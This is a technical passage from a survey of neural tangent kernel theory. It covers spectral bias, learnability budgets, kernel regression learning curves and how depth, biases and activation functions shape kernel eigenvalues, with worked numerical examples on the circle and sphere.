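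The slower decay gives more functions a finite norm, so the NTK's function space is larger. Bietti and Mairal show that an even function on the sphere belongs to this space if it has at least $p/2$ bounded derivatives. The corresponding condition for $\kappa_1$ is at least $p/2+1$. They also bound the norm needed to approximate rougher functions that only have a bounded slope. Ignoring logarithmic factors, halving the approximation error multiplies the bound by $2^{p/2-1}$ for the NTK and by $2^{p/2}$ for $\kappa_1$, which is 16 and 32 for $p=10$.

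The larger space also contains less regular functions. By the reproducing property, a function of norm one can change between $x$ and $x'$ by at most the distance between their feature vectors. For unit inputs, the square of this distance is $2\kappa_1(1)-2\kappa_1(\cos\theta)$ when only the last layer trains. When all layers train, the NTK replaces $\kappa_1$ in this expression. At small angles the distance is about $\theta$ for $\kappa_1$ and about $\sqrt{2\theta/\pi}$ for the NTK. Two inputs 0.01 radians apart thus have feature vectors about 0.01 apart under $\kappa_1$ and 0.08 apart under the NTK, and the ratio grows without limit as the angle shrinks. The NTK's feature map therefore isn't Lipschitz, though it satisfies a weaker condition that uses the square root of the distance between inputs instead of the distance itself.

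Bietti and Mairal present this as a trade-off between smoothness and approximation. Training every layer gives access to functions that vary faster. They suggest that this helps when data are plentiful and may hurt when data are scarce, though they didn't test this on a learning task. One conference reviewer noted the lack of empirical support for the bias they describe. Reviewers also questioned the assumption that inputs are uniformly distributed on the sphere, since real inputs tend to occupy a low-dimensional part of it. The kernel has a corner whatever the data, but the exact harmonics and exponents are specific to the uniform distribution.

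The exponents also describe only frequencies much higher than the dimension. In *The Spectral Bias of Polynomial Neural Networks*, Choraria, Dadi and colleagues (2022) caution that image tasks may not reach this range, because the frequencies of interest in an image are comparable to its size. They also show that the decay depends strongly on architecture. When they multiplied the outputs of two ReLU layers unit by unit before the output layer, the eigenvalues for most high degrees fell no faster than about $k^{-(p+3)/2}$, which in ten dimensions is $k^{-6.5}$ instead of $k^{-10}$. This network still favours low frequencies, but much less strongly.

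### The bias away from the training set

The derivation of the decay rates assumed infinite width and unlimited data. With a finite training set, the kernel matrix and its eigenvectors describe errors only at the training points. The example of $\cos3\varphi$ shows how misleading those errors can be. Early proofs of spectral bias covered only the training points.

Bowman and Montúfar extended the result to the whole input distribution. They compared the error $r_t$ of a finite network with the ideal error, in which each component shrinks as $e^{-\lambda_i t}$ (they set $\eta=1$). If the width is of order $T^4/\epsilon^2$ and the number of examples is of order $T^2/\epsilon^2$, ignoring logarithmic factors, then with high probability the mean squared difference between the two errors is at most $t^2\epsilon$ at all times $t$ up to a chosen stopping time $T$. The bound is tighter for the error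 along the leading eigenfunctions. It holds for any bounded target and for fully connected, convolutional and residual layers, but the proof requires a smooth activation function, which excludes ReLU.

The proof works because the network's function is simple early in training. Only a few directions in weight space substantially affect the output, so a moderate number of examples is enough to determine the network's behaviour between them. For a fixed stopping time, the width therefore needs to grow only in proportion to the number of examples, whereas most earlier theorems for general labels required it to grow as a higher power of that number.

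The guarantee covers only the beginning of training, and the width and number of examples it requires grow quickly for components that are learned more slowly. Learning all eigenfunctions with eigenvalues down to $\lambda$ takes a time of order $1/\lambda$. Guaranteeing this to accuracy $\epsilon$ requires a width of order $\lambda^{-8}/\epsilon^2$ and on the order of $\lambda^{-6}/\epsilon^2$ examples. On the circle, the eigenvalue for frequency 4 is 0.017, which makes $\lambda^{-8}$ about $10^{14}$. Basri and colleagues saw the predicted ordering in networks 256 units wide, so the width actually needed, at least for simple targets, must be far smaller than the theorem requires.

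## Predicting how many examples each function needs

The learning times in the previous section assume unlimited data. With a finite training set, the number of examples each function needs also matters. For kernel regression, a short set of equations gives the expected test error from the kernel's eigenvalues $\lambda_i$, the number of examples $n$, and the coefficients $v_i$ in the target's expansion $f^*=\sum_i v_i\phi_i$.

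Several groups derived these equations in different ways. Bordelon, Canatar and Pehlevan (2020), in *Spectrum Dependent Learning Curves in Kernel Regression and Wide Neural Networks*, tracked how the average solution changes as the training set grows by one example. Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2020), in *Spectral Bias and Task-Model Alignment Explain Generalization in Kernel Regression*, extended the theory to noisy labels and targets that the kernel cannot express. Jacot, Spadaro and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel Alignment Risk Estimator*, used random matrix theory. Simon, Dickens and colleagues (2021), in *The Eigenlearning Framework*, started from a conserved quantity and needed little more than linear algebra.

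### A fixed budget

The learnability of a function $\phi$ with mean square one is the average of $\phi(x)\hat\phi(x)$ over the input distribution, where $\hat\phi$ is the function that kernel regression returns when the training inputs are labeled with $\phi$. For an eigenfunction, learnability ranges from 0, when regression recovers none of it, to 1, when regression recovers the whole function.

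Without a ridge, $\hat\phi(x)=k(x,X)K^{-1}\phi(X)$. Adding up the learnabilities of a complete orthonormal set of functions gives

$$\sum_i\mathcal L(\phi_i)=\operatorname{tr}\Bigl[K^{-1}\sum_i\phi_i(X)\,\langle\phi_i,k(\cdot,X)\rangle\Bigr]=\operatorname{tr}\bigl[K^{-1}K\bigr]=n,$$

because the inner sum is just the kernel matrix expanded in that set. Each example therefore buys exactly one unit of learnability, whatever the kernel and whichever inputs happen to be in the training set. With a ridge $\delta$ (the letter $\lambda$ now belongs to the eigenvalues), $(K+\delta I)^{-1}$ replaces $K^{-1}$ and the total falls below $n$. Simon and colleagues checked the identity on a circle of ten points, using each of the ten eigenfunctions in turn as the target. The learnabilities summed to $n$ exactly for kernel regression and approximately for wide trained networks.

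A kernel can thus favour some functions only at the expense of others. In some cases the budget alone shows that a target needs an impractical number of examples. Let the inputs be strings of $d$ signs, with $d$ odd, and the target their parity, which depends on whether the number of plus signs is even or odd. A fully connected network's kernel never gives this function a larger eigenvalue than it gives the parity of any smaller odd-sized subset of the signs. There are $2^{d-1}$ odd-sized subsets, and the full parity is no more learnable than any of the others, so its learnability $\mathcal L$ is at most $n/2^{d-1}$. The test error is at least $(1-\mathcal L)^2$. For 21 signs, an error below 0.25 therefore takes at least 524,288 examples, a quarter of all possible inputs.

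### The learning-curve equations

With unlimited data and a ridge worth $\rho$ per example, kernel regression shrinks each coefficient $v_i$ to $v_i\lambda_i/(\lambda_i+\rho)$. The central approximation is that a finite training set has the same effect on average, for a suitable $\rho$, even when the actual ridge is zero. (In the previous section $\rho$ stood for the input distribution; from here on it is this number.) The budget then determines its value:

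$$\sum_i\frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i+\rho}+\frac{\delta}{\rho}=n,\qquad \mathcal L_i=\frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i+\rho}.$$

The left side falls as $\rho$ rises, so the equation has one positive solution, which bisection finds quickly. More examples lower $\rho$. Regression recovers most of an eigenfunction if its eigenvalue is well above $\rho$ and almost none of it if the eigenvalue is far below, which is why Jacot and colleagues call $\rho$ the signal capture threshold.

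The test error has two sources. The average prediction misses $(1-\mathcal L_i)v_i$ of each coefficient. Individual predictions also scatter around that average, because training sets differ, and the variance of coefficient $i$ is $E\,\mathcal L_i^2/n$, where $E$ is the total test error. Everything that regression has failed to capture, whether label noise of variance $\sigma^2$ or an unlearned part of the target, disturbs the coefficients in the same way. Adding the two sources gives $E=\sum_i(1-\mathcal L_i)^2v_i^2+\sigma^2+E\sum_i\mathcal L_i^2/n$, and solving for $E$ gives

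$$E=\frac{n}{n-\sum_i\mathcal L_i^2}\Bigl[\sum_i(1-\mathcal L_i)^2v_i^2+\sigma^2\Bigr].$$

This counts noise in the test labels too; subtracting $\sigma^2$ leaves the error relative to the true function.

Unlike the budget, these formulas are approximate. The derivation treats the values of the eigenfunctions at a random input as independent Gaussian variables. This is false on a circle, where a single angle determines every sine and cosine, so the formulas can work there only if replacing the true values with independent Gaussian ones has little effect on the error. *Learning Curves and Prediction Persistence to Under-Regularization of Spectral Algorithms* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reviews later proofs that drop the Gaussian assumption but rely on other conditions on how the kernel's features concentrate.

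### The circle with nine or ten examples

The previous section gave the eigenvalues for the two-layer ReLU network without biases, with a sine and a cosine at each frequency above zero. With these eigenvalues and $\rho=0.01$, the learnabilities sum to $n\approx9.5$ and their squares sum to about 6.04, so the factor in front of the error is $9.5/(9.5-6.04)\approx2.75$.

The table gives results for targets of mean square one, such as $\sqrt2\cos k\varphi$. Its last column shows the number of examples at which learnability reaches one half, which happens when $\rho=\lambda_k$.

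| Frequency $k$ | Learnability, $n\approx9.5$ | Test error, $n\approx9.5$ | Examples for learnability ½ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.98 | 0.0007 | 1.9 |
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.001 | 2.2 |
| 2 | 0.94 | 0.01 | 3.8 |
| 3 | 0 | 2.75 | never |
| 4 | 0.63 | 0.37 | 7.9 |
| 10 | 0.18 | 1.87 | 17.6 |

Frequency 10 needs between four and five times as many examples as frequency 2, although it takes about 75 times as long to train. Unlike training time, the number of examples depends mainly on how many functions have larger eigenvalues and so are learned first. On the circle, each even frequency has only two functions, so increasing the frequency by two requires roughly three more examples.

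At frequency 3 the error is well above 1, the error of a learner that always predicts zero. The network's prediction contains no frequency-3 component, so its error is 1 plus the mean square of whatever it predicts instead. The variance formula gives a mean square of 1.75, with about 0.28 in the constant, 0.56 at frequency 1, 0.51 at frequency 2, 0.23 at frequency 4 and the rest at higher frequencies. At nine or ten points, the labels of $\cos3\varphi$ look partly like a mixture of simpler waves, and regression fits that mixture. The same thing happens at frequency 10, but the error there eventually falls.

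This overfitting can begin with the first example. After one example $x_1$, the prediction on the circle is $f^*(x_1)\Theta(x,x_1)/2$, and averaging its squared error over $x_1$ gives exactly $1-\lambda_k+\tfrac14\sum_i\lambda_i^2$ for a target of frequency $k$. The sum of squares is 0.92, so the error drops to 0.73 for frequency 1 but rises to 1.07 for frequency 2, even though regression later learns that frequency well. Simon and colleagues find from their general formula that the error at first rises for every eigenfunction with $\lambda_i<\sum_j\lambda_j^2/\bigl(2(\sum_j\lambda_j+\delta)\bigr)$. Without a ridge, this threshold is 0.23 on the circle.

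Later examples mostly help functions that are already half learned. A new example raises each function's learnability $\mathcal L_i$ in proportion to $\mathcal L_i(1-\mathcal L_i)$. At $n\approx9.5$, the next example raises the learnability of each frequency-4 function by about 0.07 and that of each frequency-1 function by less than 0.01.

### What a ridge costs

A ridge uses up $\delta/\rho$ units of the learnability budget, but it also lowers the factor in front of the error. With about 19.5 examples on the circle and no ridge, $\rho$ is 0.0017, and the errors are 0.02 at frequency 4 and 2.29 at frequency 3. A ridge of 0.1 raises $\rho$ to 0.01 and so uses up ten units. The error at frequency 4 rises to 0.20, and the error at frequency 3 falls to 1.45. Whether the ridge helps overall depends on how much of the labels the kernel can learn.

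Stopping gradient descent early acts much like adding a ridge, with $n/\delta$ corresponding to training time. Simon and colleagues use this to explain why Nakkiran and colleagues (2020) found that networks stopped after the same number of steps perform about equally well on training sets of different sizes, until they have fitted the smaller sets. Let $\rho_0$ be the value of $\rho$ without a ridge. When training time is well below $1/\rho_0$, $\rho$ is close to $\delta/n$, and adding examples without training longer makes little difference. Beyond $1/\rho_0$, $\rho$ stays near $\rho_0$, and training longer makes little difference. For the 9.5 examples on the circle, the transition occurs at $\eta t\approx100$, in the units of the previous section.

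Their analysis assumes that the eigenvalues fall as a power law. To support it, they compare the curves of a residual convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with those of kernel regression on MNIST. The two sets of curves have the same shape, including the point at which curves for different $n$ separate. Because both the model and the data differ, the comparison supports the mechanism but not the numerical predictions.

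### Task-model alignment

The target enters the error formula only through $v_i^2$, the variance that it places on each eigenfunction. Canatar and colleagues summarize this with the cumulative power

$$C(m)=\frac{\sum_{i\le m}v_i^2}{\sum_i v_i^2},$$

the share of the target's variance in the $m$ eigenfunctions with the largest eigenvalues. They call a kernel and a task well aligned when $C$ rises quickly. If one noiseless target has a higher $C(m)$ than another at every $m$, and the eigenvalues are the same, then its error as a fraction of its variance is lower for every number of examples. This follows because $(1-\mathcal L_i)^2$ grows as the eigenvalues shrink.

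With the NTK of a two-layer network, telling MNIST 0s from 1s took fewer examples than telling 8s from 9s. The eigenvalues on the two sets of images were nearly equal, so they couldn't explain the gap, but cumulative power, $C(m)$, rose much faster for 0s and 1s. Comparing $C(m)$ was informative here because the eigenvalues were so close. Two kernels with very different eigenvalues can have the same $C(m)$ and still need different numbers of examples, so $C(m)$ alone doesn't determine which kernel is better.

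Any target variance on eigenfunctions with zero eigenvalue acts as noise, since no number of examples recovers it. Noise can make the error rise as data accumulate. Suppose a kernel has exactly 100 nonzero eigenvalues, all equal, and the target has mean square one and lies within the span of their eigenfunctions. Let $\alpha=n/100$. With $n<100$ examples and no ridge, every learnability is $\alpha$, the factor in front is $1/(1-\alpha)$, and the error relative to the true function is $(1-\alpha)+\sigma^2\alpha/(1-\alpha)$. Above 100 examples, the error is $\sigma^2/(\alpha-1)$. With a noise variance of 0.1, it is 0.6 at 50 examples, 1.0 at 90, 9.9 at 99 and 0.1 at 200. The error peaks because near 100 examples all the learnability is concentrated on 100 functions, which the kernel uses to fit the noise. Spreading learnability over a longer tail of eigenvalues lowers the peak, as does a ridge.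 Canatar and colleagues observed such a peak for a Gaussian kernel on noisy MNIST and CIFAR-10 labels, and traced it entirely to the variance between training sets.

Real spectra often fall roughly as power laws, and the error then does too. If the eigenvalues fall as $i^{-b}$ and the target's variance as $i^{-a}$, Bordelon and colleagues find that noiseless ridgeless regression on $n$ examples has an error of order $n^{-\min(a-1,\,2b)}$. The first exponent comes from the target's variance in functions beyond the first $n$ or so, which $n$ examples are too few to learn. The second comes from small remaining errors in the functions already learned. On the circle, $b=2$. A triangle wave made up of even frequencies has $a=4$, so doubling the examples should eventually divide its error by 8. For smoother even targets, doubling the examples should eventually divide the error by at most 16.

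### Comparison with experiments

The equations closely fit results on synthetic data. Bordelon and colleagues trained a two-layer network with 10,000 hidden units on inputs from a 30-dimensional sphere, with targets of a single polynomial degree. They plotted its error beside that of NTK regression and the predicted curve, and described the fit as perfect. A four-layer network with only 500 units per hidden layer also matched its predicted curves. It began to learn degree 2 after about 200 examples and did not learn degree 4 in the range they tried. Simon and colleagues found good agreement for networks with four hidden layers of width 500 on circles, spheres and strings of signs, as well as on pairs of classes from MNIST and CIFAR-10. The theory still fit well when they reduced the width to 20 in one of these tasks.

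The image tests are weaker as predictions, because real data have no formulas for $\lambda_i$ and $v_i$. For MNIST, Bordelon and colleagues treated 8,000 images as the whole distribution, computed the eigenvalues from all the images and the coefficients from all their labels, and then predicted the error of training on a subset. The predicted curve matched both kernel regression and a trained network. This confirms that the equations give the right error when the eigenvalues and coefficients are known, but computing the coefficients required the same labels that the trained model was supposed to predict.

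The estimator of Jacot and colleagues avoids the problem by using only the training set. In the theory, test error and mean squared training error differ by the factor $(n\rho/\delta)^2$, and $\rho$ is close to $1/\operatorname{tr}(K+\delta I)^{-1}$. The training residuals are $\delta(K+\delta I)^{-1}y$. Putting these together, the ridge cancels outside the inverses and leaves

$$E\approx\frac{n\;y^\top(K+\delta I)^{-2}y}{\bigl[\operatorname{tr}(K+\delta I)^{-1}\bigr]^2}.$$

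Statisticians know the same expression as generalized cross-validation. In tests with Gaussian kernels of many widths and ridges, it closely followed the measured error on 2,000 MNIST images of 7s and 9s and on 1,000 examples from Higgs, a particle-physics dataset. Researchers can use it to compare kernels before collecting test data, but it can't be used to tell which functions a kernel has learned, because it doesn't separate the eigenfunctions.

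### The staircase in high dimensions

On a sphere in many dimensions, the number of independent spherical harmonics grows steeply with their degree. In 100 dimensions there are 100 of degree 1, 5,049 of degree 2 and 171,600 of degree 3. If the inputs are spread evenly over the sphere and the kernel is rotation-invariant, meaning that it depends only on the inputs' lengths and the angle between them, all harmonics of one degree have the same eigenvalue and therefore the same learnability. Learnabilities sum to at most the number of examples, so with 1,000 examples no such kernel can give a degree-2 harmonic a learnability above $1{,}000/5{,}049\approx0.20$ or a degree-3 harmonic one above 0.006. Their test errors are at least 0.64 and 0.99 of the target's variance.

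Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2020) proved the general result in *Linearized two-layers neural networks in high dimension*. Suppose $n$ lies between $d^\ell$ and $d^{\ell+1}$, separated from each by at least a factor of a small power of $d$. Then, as $d$ grows, any method based on a rotation-invariant kernel can fit at most the target's components of degree $\ell$ or lower. Kernel ridge regression achieves this limit, and does best as the ridge goes to zero. The error falls in steps, one for each degree, when plotted against $n$ on a logarithmic scale. The theorem applies to the NTK of a fully connected network of any depth, but networks whose kernels change during training can do better than this limit on some targets.

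The learning-curve equations describe how the error falls within each step. For the NTK, the degree-$k$ eigenvalue is roughly inversely proportional to the number of functions of that degree, so $\rho$ passes the eigenvalues one degree at a time. Bordelon and colleagues show that with $n=\alpha d^\ell$ examples, the error in degree $\ell$ eventually falls as $1/\alpha^2$, while lower degrees have already been learned and learning of higher degrees has not begun. A larger ridge makes the steps later and more gradual.

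Finite width sets a similar limit, even with unlimited data. Ghorbani and colleagues show that a linearized two-layer network with between $d^\ell$ and $d^{\ell+1}$ hidden units can fit polynomials of degree at most $\ell$ when only the output weights are trained, and at most $\ell+1$ when only the hidden weights are trained. In their simulations with up to 100 dimensions, training only the output weights did no better on a simple quadratic than predicting a constant.

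In this setting, the effect of fitting the labels exactly depends on how smooth the target is. Lu and colleagues study how the error changes as the ridge shrinks from its best value to zero, with $n$ growing as a fixed power of $d$. For rougher targets, the error keeps the best possible order of magnitude all the way to an exact fit. For sufficiently smooth targets, the error is larger by a power of $d$ over a range of small ridges. Their theorem on the sphere requires the kernel to be an infinitely smooth function of $x\cdot x'$, which excludes the ReLU kernels of the previous section because they have a corner where the two inputs coincide.

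### From the sphere to real images

Real inputs vary far more in some directions than in others, and then degree no longer fixes the order of learning. Karkada, Turnbull and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Kernel Regression Learning Curves from Only Raw Data Statistics*, propose an approximate formula for the eigenvalues and eigenfunctions of any rotation-invariant kernel on such data. It requires the covariance matrix of the inputs, whose eigenvalues $\gamma_1\ge\gamma_2\ge\dots$ are the variances along the principal directions. It also requires coefficients $c_\ell$ from the expansion of the kernel at the typical length of the data,

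$$k(x,x')=\sum_\ell\frac{c_\ell}{\ell!}(x\cdot x')^\ell.$$

Let $z_i$ be the coordinate of $x$ along principal direction $i$, rescaled to variance one. Each eigenfunction is then a product of Hermite polynomials, the polynomials that are orthonormal under a Gaussian distribution: $h_1(z)=z$, $h_2(z)=(z^2-1)/\sqrt2$ and so on. If the product has degree $\alpha_i$ in direction $i$ and total degree $|\alpha|$, its eigenvalue is

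$$\lambda_\alpha\approx c_{|\alpha|}\prod_i\gamma_i^{\alpha_i}.$$

The case of one Gaussian variable $z$ shows why the eigenfunctions are approximately Hermite polynomials. If each term of the kernel is much smaller than the one before, the first eigenfunction is nearly constant and the second is nearly linear. The third must be orthogonal to the constant, so it is nearly $z^2$ minus its mean, which is $z^2-1$. Making each higher power orthogonal to the lower ones gives the remaining Hermite polynomials. When all the variances equal $1/d$, the eigenvalue depends only on the degree $k$, as $c_k/d^k$, which produces the staircase again.

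When the variances are unequal, the kernel can learn a quadratic function from fewer examples than a linear one. The quadratic along the strongest direction has eigenvalue $c_2\gamma_1^2$, and a linear function along direction $j$ has eigenvalue $c_1\gamma_j$, so the quadratic ranks higher whenever $\gamma_j<(c_2/c_1)\gamma_1^2$. For a Gaussian kernel $e^{-\|x-x'\|^2/2\sigma^2}$, where $\sigma$ is now the kernel's width, $c_2/c_1=1/\sigma^2$. With $\sigma^2=10$, $\gamma_1=1$ and a weak direction with $\gamma_j=0.02$, the quadratic has eigenvalue $1/100=0.01$ and the linear function has $0.02/10=0.002$, apart from a common factor. Once there are enough examples to bring $\rho$ down to 0.005 in the same units, their learnabilities are 0.67 and 0.29, and the error on the linear target is more than four times that on the quadratic. In this example, the quadratic ranks above every linear function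 along a direction with less than a tenth of the top variance.

Karkada and colleagues prove the formula for Gaussian data in two limits, as the width of a Gaussian kernel grows without bound and as a kernel's coefficients $c_\ell$ fall ever faster. For real images the formula is a conjecture, which they call the Hermite eigenstructure ansatz. They tested it on CIFAR-5m (millions of synthetic images in the style of CIFAR-10), SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and ImageNet (a large collection of photographs). Across four pairings of kernel and dataset, the predicted eigenvalues and eigenfunctions were close to those of the actual kernel matrices.

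They then put the formula into the learning-curve equations. For polynomial targets, this gave accurate error curves and, on ImageNet, predicted the number of examples needed to reach a given error, including the constant prefactor. It also predicted error curves for real labels reduced to two classes. The method never builds or diagonalizes a kernel matrix, but it does need labelled data to estimate the target's coefficients. Because images are not exactly Gaussian, the Hermite polynomials overlap slightly on them, and estimating the coefficients directly counts some of the target's variance more than once. The researchers therefore made the polynomials orthogonal on the sample before measuring the coefficients. The same eigenvalues also predict an order of learning in networks whose kernels change during training.

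The approximation needs three conditions, each of which was deliberately violated in turn. The first is that $c_{\ell+1}\gamma_1$ is much smaller than $c_\ell$; otherwise the successive powers mix. Narrowing the Gaussian kernel on a fixed dataset eventually violates this condition and makes the approximation inaccurate.

The second condition applies to kernels with a corner where the two inputs coincide, such as the ReLU NTK. For these kernels, the expansion in powers of $x\cdot x'$ holds only when all inputs have nearly the same length, which requires a high effective dimension $d_{\text{eff}}=(\sum_i\gamma_i)^2/\sum_i\gamma_i^2$. For Gaussian data, the squared length has a relative variance of $2/d_{\text{eff}}$, so at an effective dimension of 20 its standard deviation is about 32% of its mean. In the example above, the few dominant directions that let quadratics overtake linear functions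 also lower the effective dimension, which makes this condition harder to meet. The Gaussian kernel is smooth and doesn't need this condition.

The third condition is that the data are close enough to Gaussian. The formula's predictions became less accurate from CIFAR to SVHN to MNIST to tabular data, as the distributions along individual coordinates became less Gaussian. The formula works better on complicated images than on simple ones, and success on ImageNet does not guarantee success on a small table of measurements.

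## Choosing depth, activation function, biases and skip connections

The learning-curve equations use a kernel's eigenvalues as inputs. In a fully connected network, those eigenvalues depend on the depth, the activation function, whether the hidden units have biases and whether there are skip connections. Some of these choices determine which functions the network can learn at all, while others only change how strongly it favors some learnable functions over others.

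### Biases

Giving each hidden unit a trainable bias that starts at zero lets a two-layer ReLU network learn the odd frequencies it otherwise cannot learn, because the bias adds the term $\kappa_0(u)$ to the kernel, where $u$ is the cosine of the angle between two inputs. The output's derivative with respect to a unit's bias is its derivative with respect to the unit's weights without the factor $x$. For inputs of length one, the kernel therefore changes from $u\kappa_0(u)+\kappa_1(u)$ to $(u+1)\kappa_0(u)+\kappa_1(u)$.

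On the circle, the extra term $\kappa_0=1-\theta/\pi$ has eigenvalue $1/2$ for the constant, $2/(\pi^2k^2)$ for odd $k$ and zero for even $k\ge 2$. It adds weight to the constant, to frequency 1 and to the odd frequencies from 3 up, where the original kernel had none. Frequency 3 gets an eigenvalue of 0.0225, between those of frequencies 2 and 4, and its learning time drops from infinity to 133 in the units used earlier. Basri and colleagues derived the same pattern for a network that trains only its hidden weights and biases. Eigenvalues fall as $1/k^2$ for both odd and even frequencies, so the two take similar times to learn.

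The new functions use up part of the learnability budget. According to the equations in the previous section, frequency 3 reaches a learnability of one half at about 10 examples, but frequency 4 now reaches it at about 11.5 instead of 7.9. A designer who knows that the target takes the same value at $x$ and $-x$ therefore does slightly better without biases. Biases that start at zero have no effect if only the last layer is trained, because they stay at zero.

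### Why depth leaves the decay rate unchanged

The eigenvalues of high-degree functions depend on how smooth the kernel is where two inputs coincide. *Deep Equals Shallow for ReLU Networks in Kernel Regimes* (Bietti and Bach, 2020) gives a general rule for inputs spread uniformly over the sphere in $p$ dimensions. If the kernel for two nearly identical inputs with cosine $1-t$ equals a polynomial in $t$ plus a term $c\,t^\nu$, where $\nu$ is not an integer, then its eigenvalues at degree $k$ fall as $k^{-p-2\nu+1}$. The kernel's behaviour at opposite inputs also matters, but for ReLU networks it affects only the constants for even and odd degrees. The rule requires the kernel to be smooth except where inputs are identical or opposite.

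The two building blocks of every ReLU kernel have the expansions

$$\kappa_0(1-t)=1-\tfrac{\sqrt2}{\pi}\,t^{1/2}+\dots,\qquad \kappa_1(1-t)=1-t+\tfrac{2\sqrt2}{3\pi}\,t^{3/2}+\dots$$

Adding a layer substitutes $\kappa_1$ into itself, which gives $1-t+2\cdot\frac{2\sqrt2}{3\pi}t^{3/2}+\dots$. This doubles the coefficient of $t^{3/2}$ but leaves the exponent unchanged. Substituting $\kappa_1$ into $\kappa_0$ likewise preserves the exponent $1/2$. The NTK recursion only composes, multiplies and adds these functions, so for any number of hidden layers, the first non-integer power in the NTK is $t^{1/2}$ and its eigenvalues fall as $k^{-p}$. Those of the NNGP kernel fall as $k^{-p-2}$. With two or more hidden layers, the odd degrees have positive eigenvalues even without biases.

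The Laplace kernel $e^{-c\|x-x'\|}$, a standard kernel that long predates the NTK, also begins with a term in $t^{1/2}$. Geifman, Yadav and colleagues (2020), in *On the Similarity between the Laplace and Neural Tangent Kernels*, proved that on the sphere the Laplace kernel has the same function space as the NTK of a ReLU network with one hidden layer and biases. For deeper networks they proved only that the NTK's space is at least as large. Chen and Xu (2020), in *Deep Neural Tangent Kernel and Laplace Kernel Have the Same RKHS*, proved that the spaces are equal for deeper networks too by comparing the kernels' power series. Bietti and Bach's decay rates imply the same result.

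If two kernels have the same function space, any function with a finite norm under one has a finite norm under the other, and the two norms differ by at most a constant factor. That factor may be large, so the kernels can still give different predictions from a finite dataset. In practice, accuracy differed little when Bietti and Bach trained kernel classifiers on 50,000 images from MNIST and from Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing images. NTKs with one to four hidden layers reached between 98.46% and 98.53% on MNIST and between 90.50% and 90.65% on Fashion-MNIST. The Laplace kernel reached 98.39% and 90.38%.

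The result is specific to activations like ReLU. For a step function, which outputs 0 or 1, Bietti and Bach show that every added layer halves the exponent $\nu$ in the NNGP kernel. In ten dimensions, the eigenvalues fall as $k^{-10}$ with one hidden layer, $k^{-9.5}$ with two and close to $k^{-9}$ with many. But a step function has zero slope almost everywhere, so gradient descent can't train the layers beneath it. The theorem also covers only kernels, so the effect of depth remains open for networks whose kernels change during training.

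### What depth still changes

Although the exponent stays fixed, the constant in front of it grows. Following the $t^{1/2}$ term through the recursion shows that an NTK with $L$ hidden layers, scaled so that identical inputs have similarity 1, falls off with the angle $\theta$ as

$$\frac{\Theta^L}{L+1}\approx1-\frac{L}{2\pi}\,\theta$$

when $\theta$ is small. The corner gets sharper in proportion to depth, and so does the weight on very high degrees. The Laplace kernel starts as $1-c\,\theta$, so depth plays much the same part in the NTK as the constant $c$ does there. Geifman and colleagues also note that deeper networks correspond to larger values of $c$.

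The decay rate describes degrees well above $p$, but image datasets are too small for networks to learn functions of such high degree. Yang and Salman (2019) point out in *A Fine-Grained Spectral Perspective on Neural Networks* that inputs with 576 coordinates have about $5\times10^{11}$ independent functions of degree 5, while ImageNet has roughly $1.5\times10^7$ images. They also prove that in high dimensions the kernel's weight on the low degrees, which do matter, depends on its derivatives at $u=0$, where the inputs are orthogonal. As the dimension grows, the share of the kernel's total weight on degree $k$ approaches the coefficient of $u^k$ in its power series, divided by the kernel's value at $u=1$.

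For the ReLU NTK without biases, expanding the recursion gives these shares:

| Hidden layers | Degree 0 | Degree 1 | Degree 2 | Degree 3 and above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 50% | 24% | 10% |
| 2 | 23% | 32% | 21% | 25% |
| Infinitely many | 25% | 0% | 0% | 75% |

A second hidden layer more than doubles the share of the higher degrees, mostly by reducing the share of linear functions. According to the learning-curve equations, this helps with complicated targets and hurts with nearly linear ones. The gain doesn't continue indefinitely, because in the last row the 75% lies at ever higher degrees and the share of each degree from 1 upwards has gone to zero.

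For a given degree above 1, the share can therefore rise with depth and then fall. Yang and Salman call the turning point the optimal depth. They report the same pattern in trained networks, where deeper networks learned more complex functions better until further depth became harmful. Their prediction uses an eigenfunction's share of the total weight as a rule of thumb for how easy it is to learn. On the circle, we can see why the optimal depth changes with complexity. A deep network's kernel has a narrow peak near $\theta=0$ with a width of order $1/L$, which spreads its weight over all frequencies up to about $L$. Once $L$ is well above a given frequency, more layers only reduce that frequency's share.

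### Smooth and purpose-built activation functions

An infinitely smooth activation produces a kernel without a corner, and the eigenvalues then fall faster than any power of $k$. The function $\sigma(z)=\sin z+\cos z$ gives a simple example. For inputs of length one its NNGP kernel is exactly $e^{u-1}$, and with one hidden layer its NTK is $(1+u)e^{u-1}$. This equals 2 for identical inputs, as the ReLU NTK without biases does, so the two have the same total weight to distribute. On the circle, the eigenvalues are:

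| Frequency | ReLU | ReLU with biases | $\sin z+\cos z$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.608 | 1.108 | 0.674 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.703 | 0.466 |
| 2 | 0.158 | 0.158 | 0.158 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.0225 | 0.0336 |
| 4 | 0.017 | 0.017 | 0.0051 |
| 10 | 0.0021 | 0.0021 | 0.0000000011 |

The smooth activation and ReLU have similar learning times up to frequency 2, but at frequency 10 the learning time is about 1,400 for ReLU and 2.7 billion for the smooth activation. A smooth activation suits smooth targets because it gives very little weight to anything else, which also makes it a poor choice when fine detail matters.

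A designer can also start from the kernel and work back to the activation. Let $h_i$ be the orthonormal Hermite polynomials of the previous section, and expand the activation as $\sigma(z)=\sum_i a_ih_i(z)$. For inputs of length one, the NNGP kernel is $\sum_i a_i^2u^i$, so Bietti and Bach obtain a target kernel $\sum_i b_iu^i$, with all $b_i\ge 0$, by setting $a_i=\pm\sqrt{b_i}$. For a network with one hidden layer, the NTK is $\sum_i(1+i)a_i^2u^i$, because differentiating $h_i$ yields $\sqrt{i}\,h_{i-1}$, so they set $a_i=\pm\sqrt{b_i/(1+i)}$ instead. Since the signs are free, very different activations can share a kernel. For example, $e^{z-1}$ has the same NNGP kernel and NTK as $\sin z+\cos z$.

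In *Reverse Engineering the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2022), Simon, Anand and DeWeese proved that a network with one hidden layer and a suitable activation can realize any kernel that depends only on the inner product of normalized inputs and is positive-semidefinite in every dimension. This includes the kernels of deep fully connected networks. Extra layers are therefore one convenient way to shape the kernel's power series in the inner product, but in the kernel limit they never give a fully connected network a bias that a single hidden layer couldn't have. The construction needs inputs of fixed norm, because most activations built this way respond differently when the input is rescaled.

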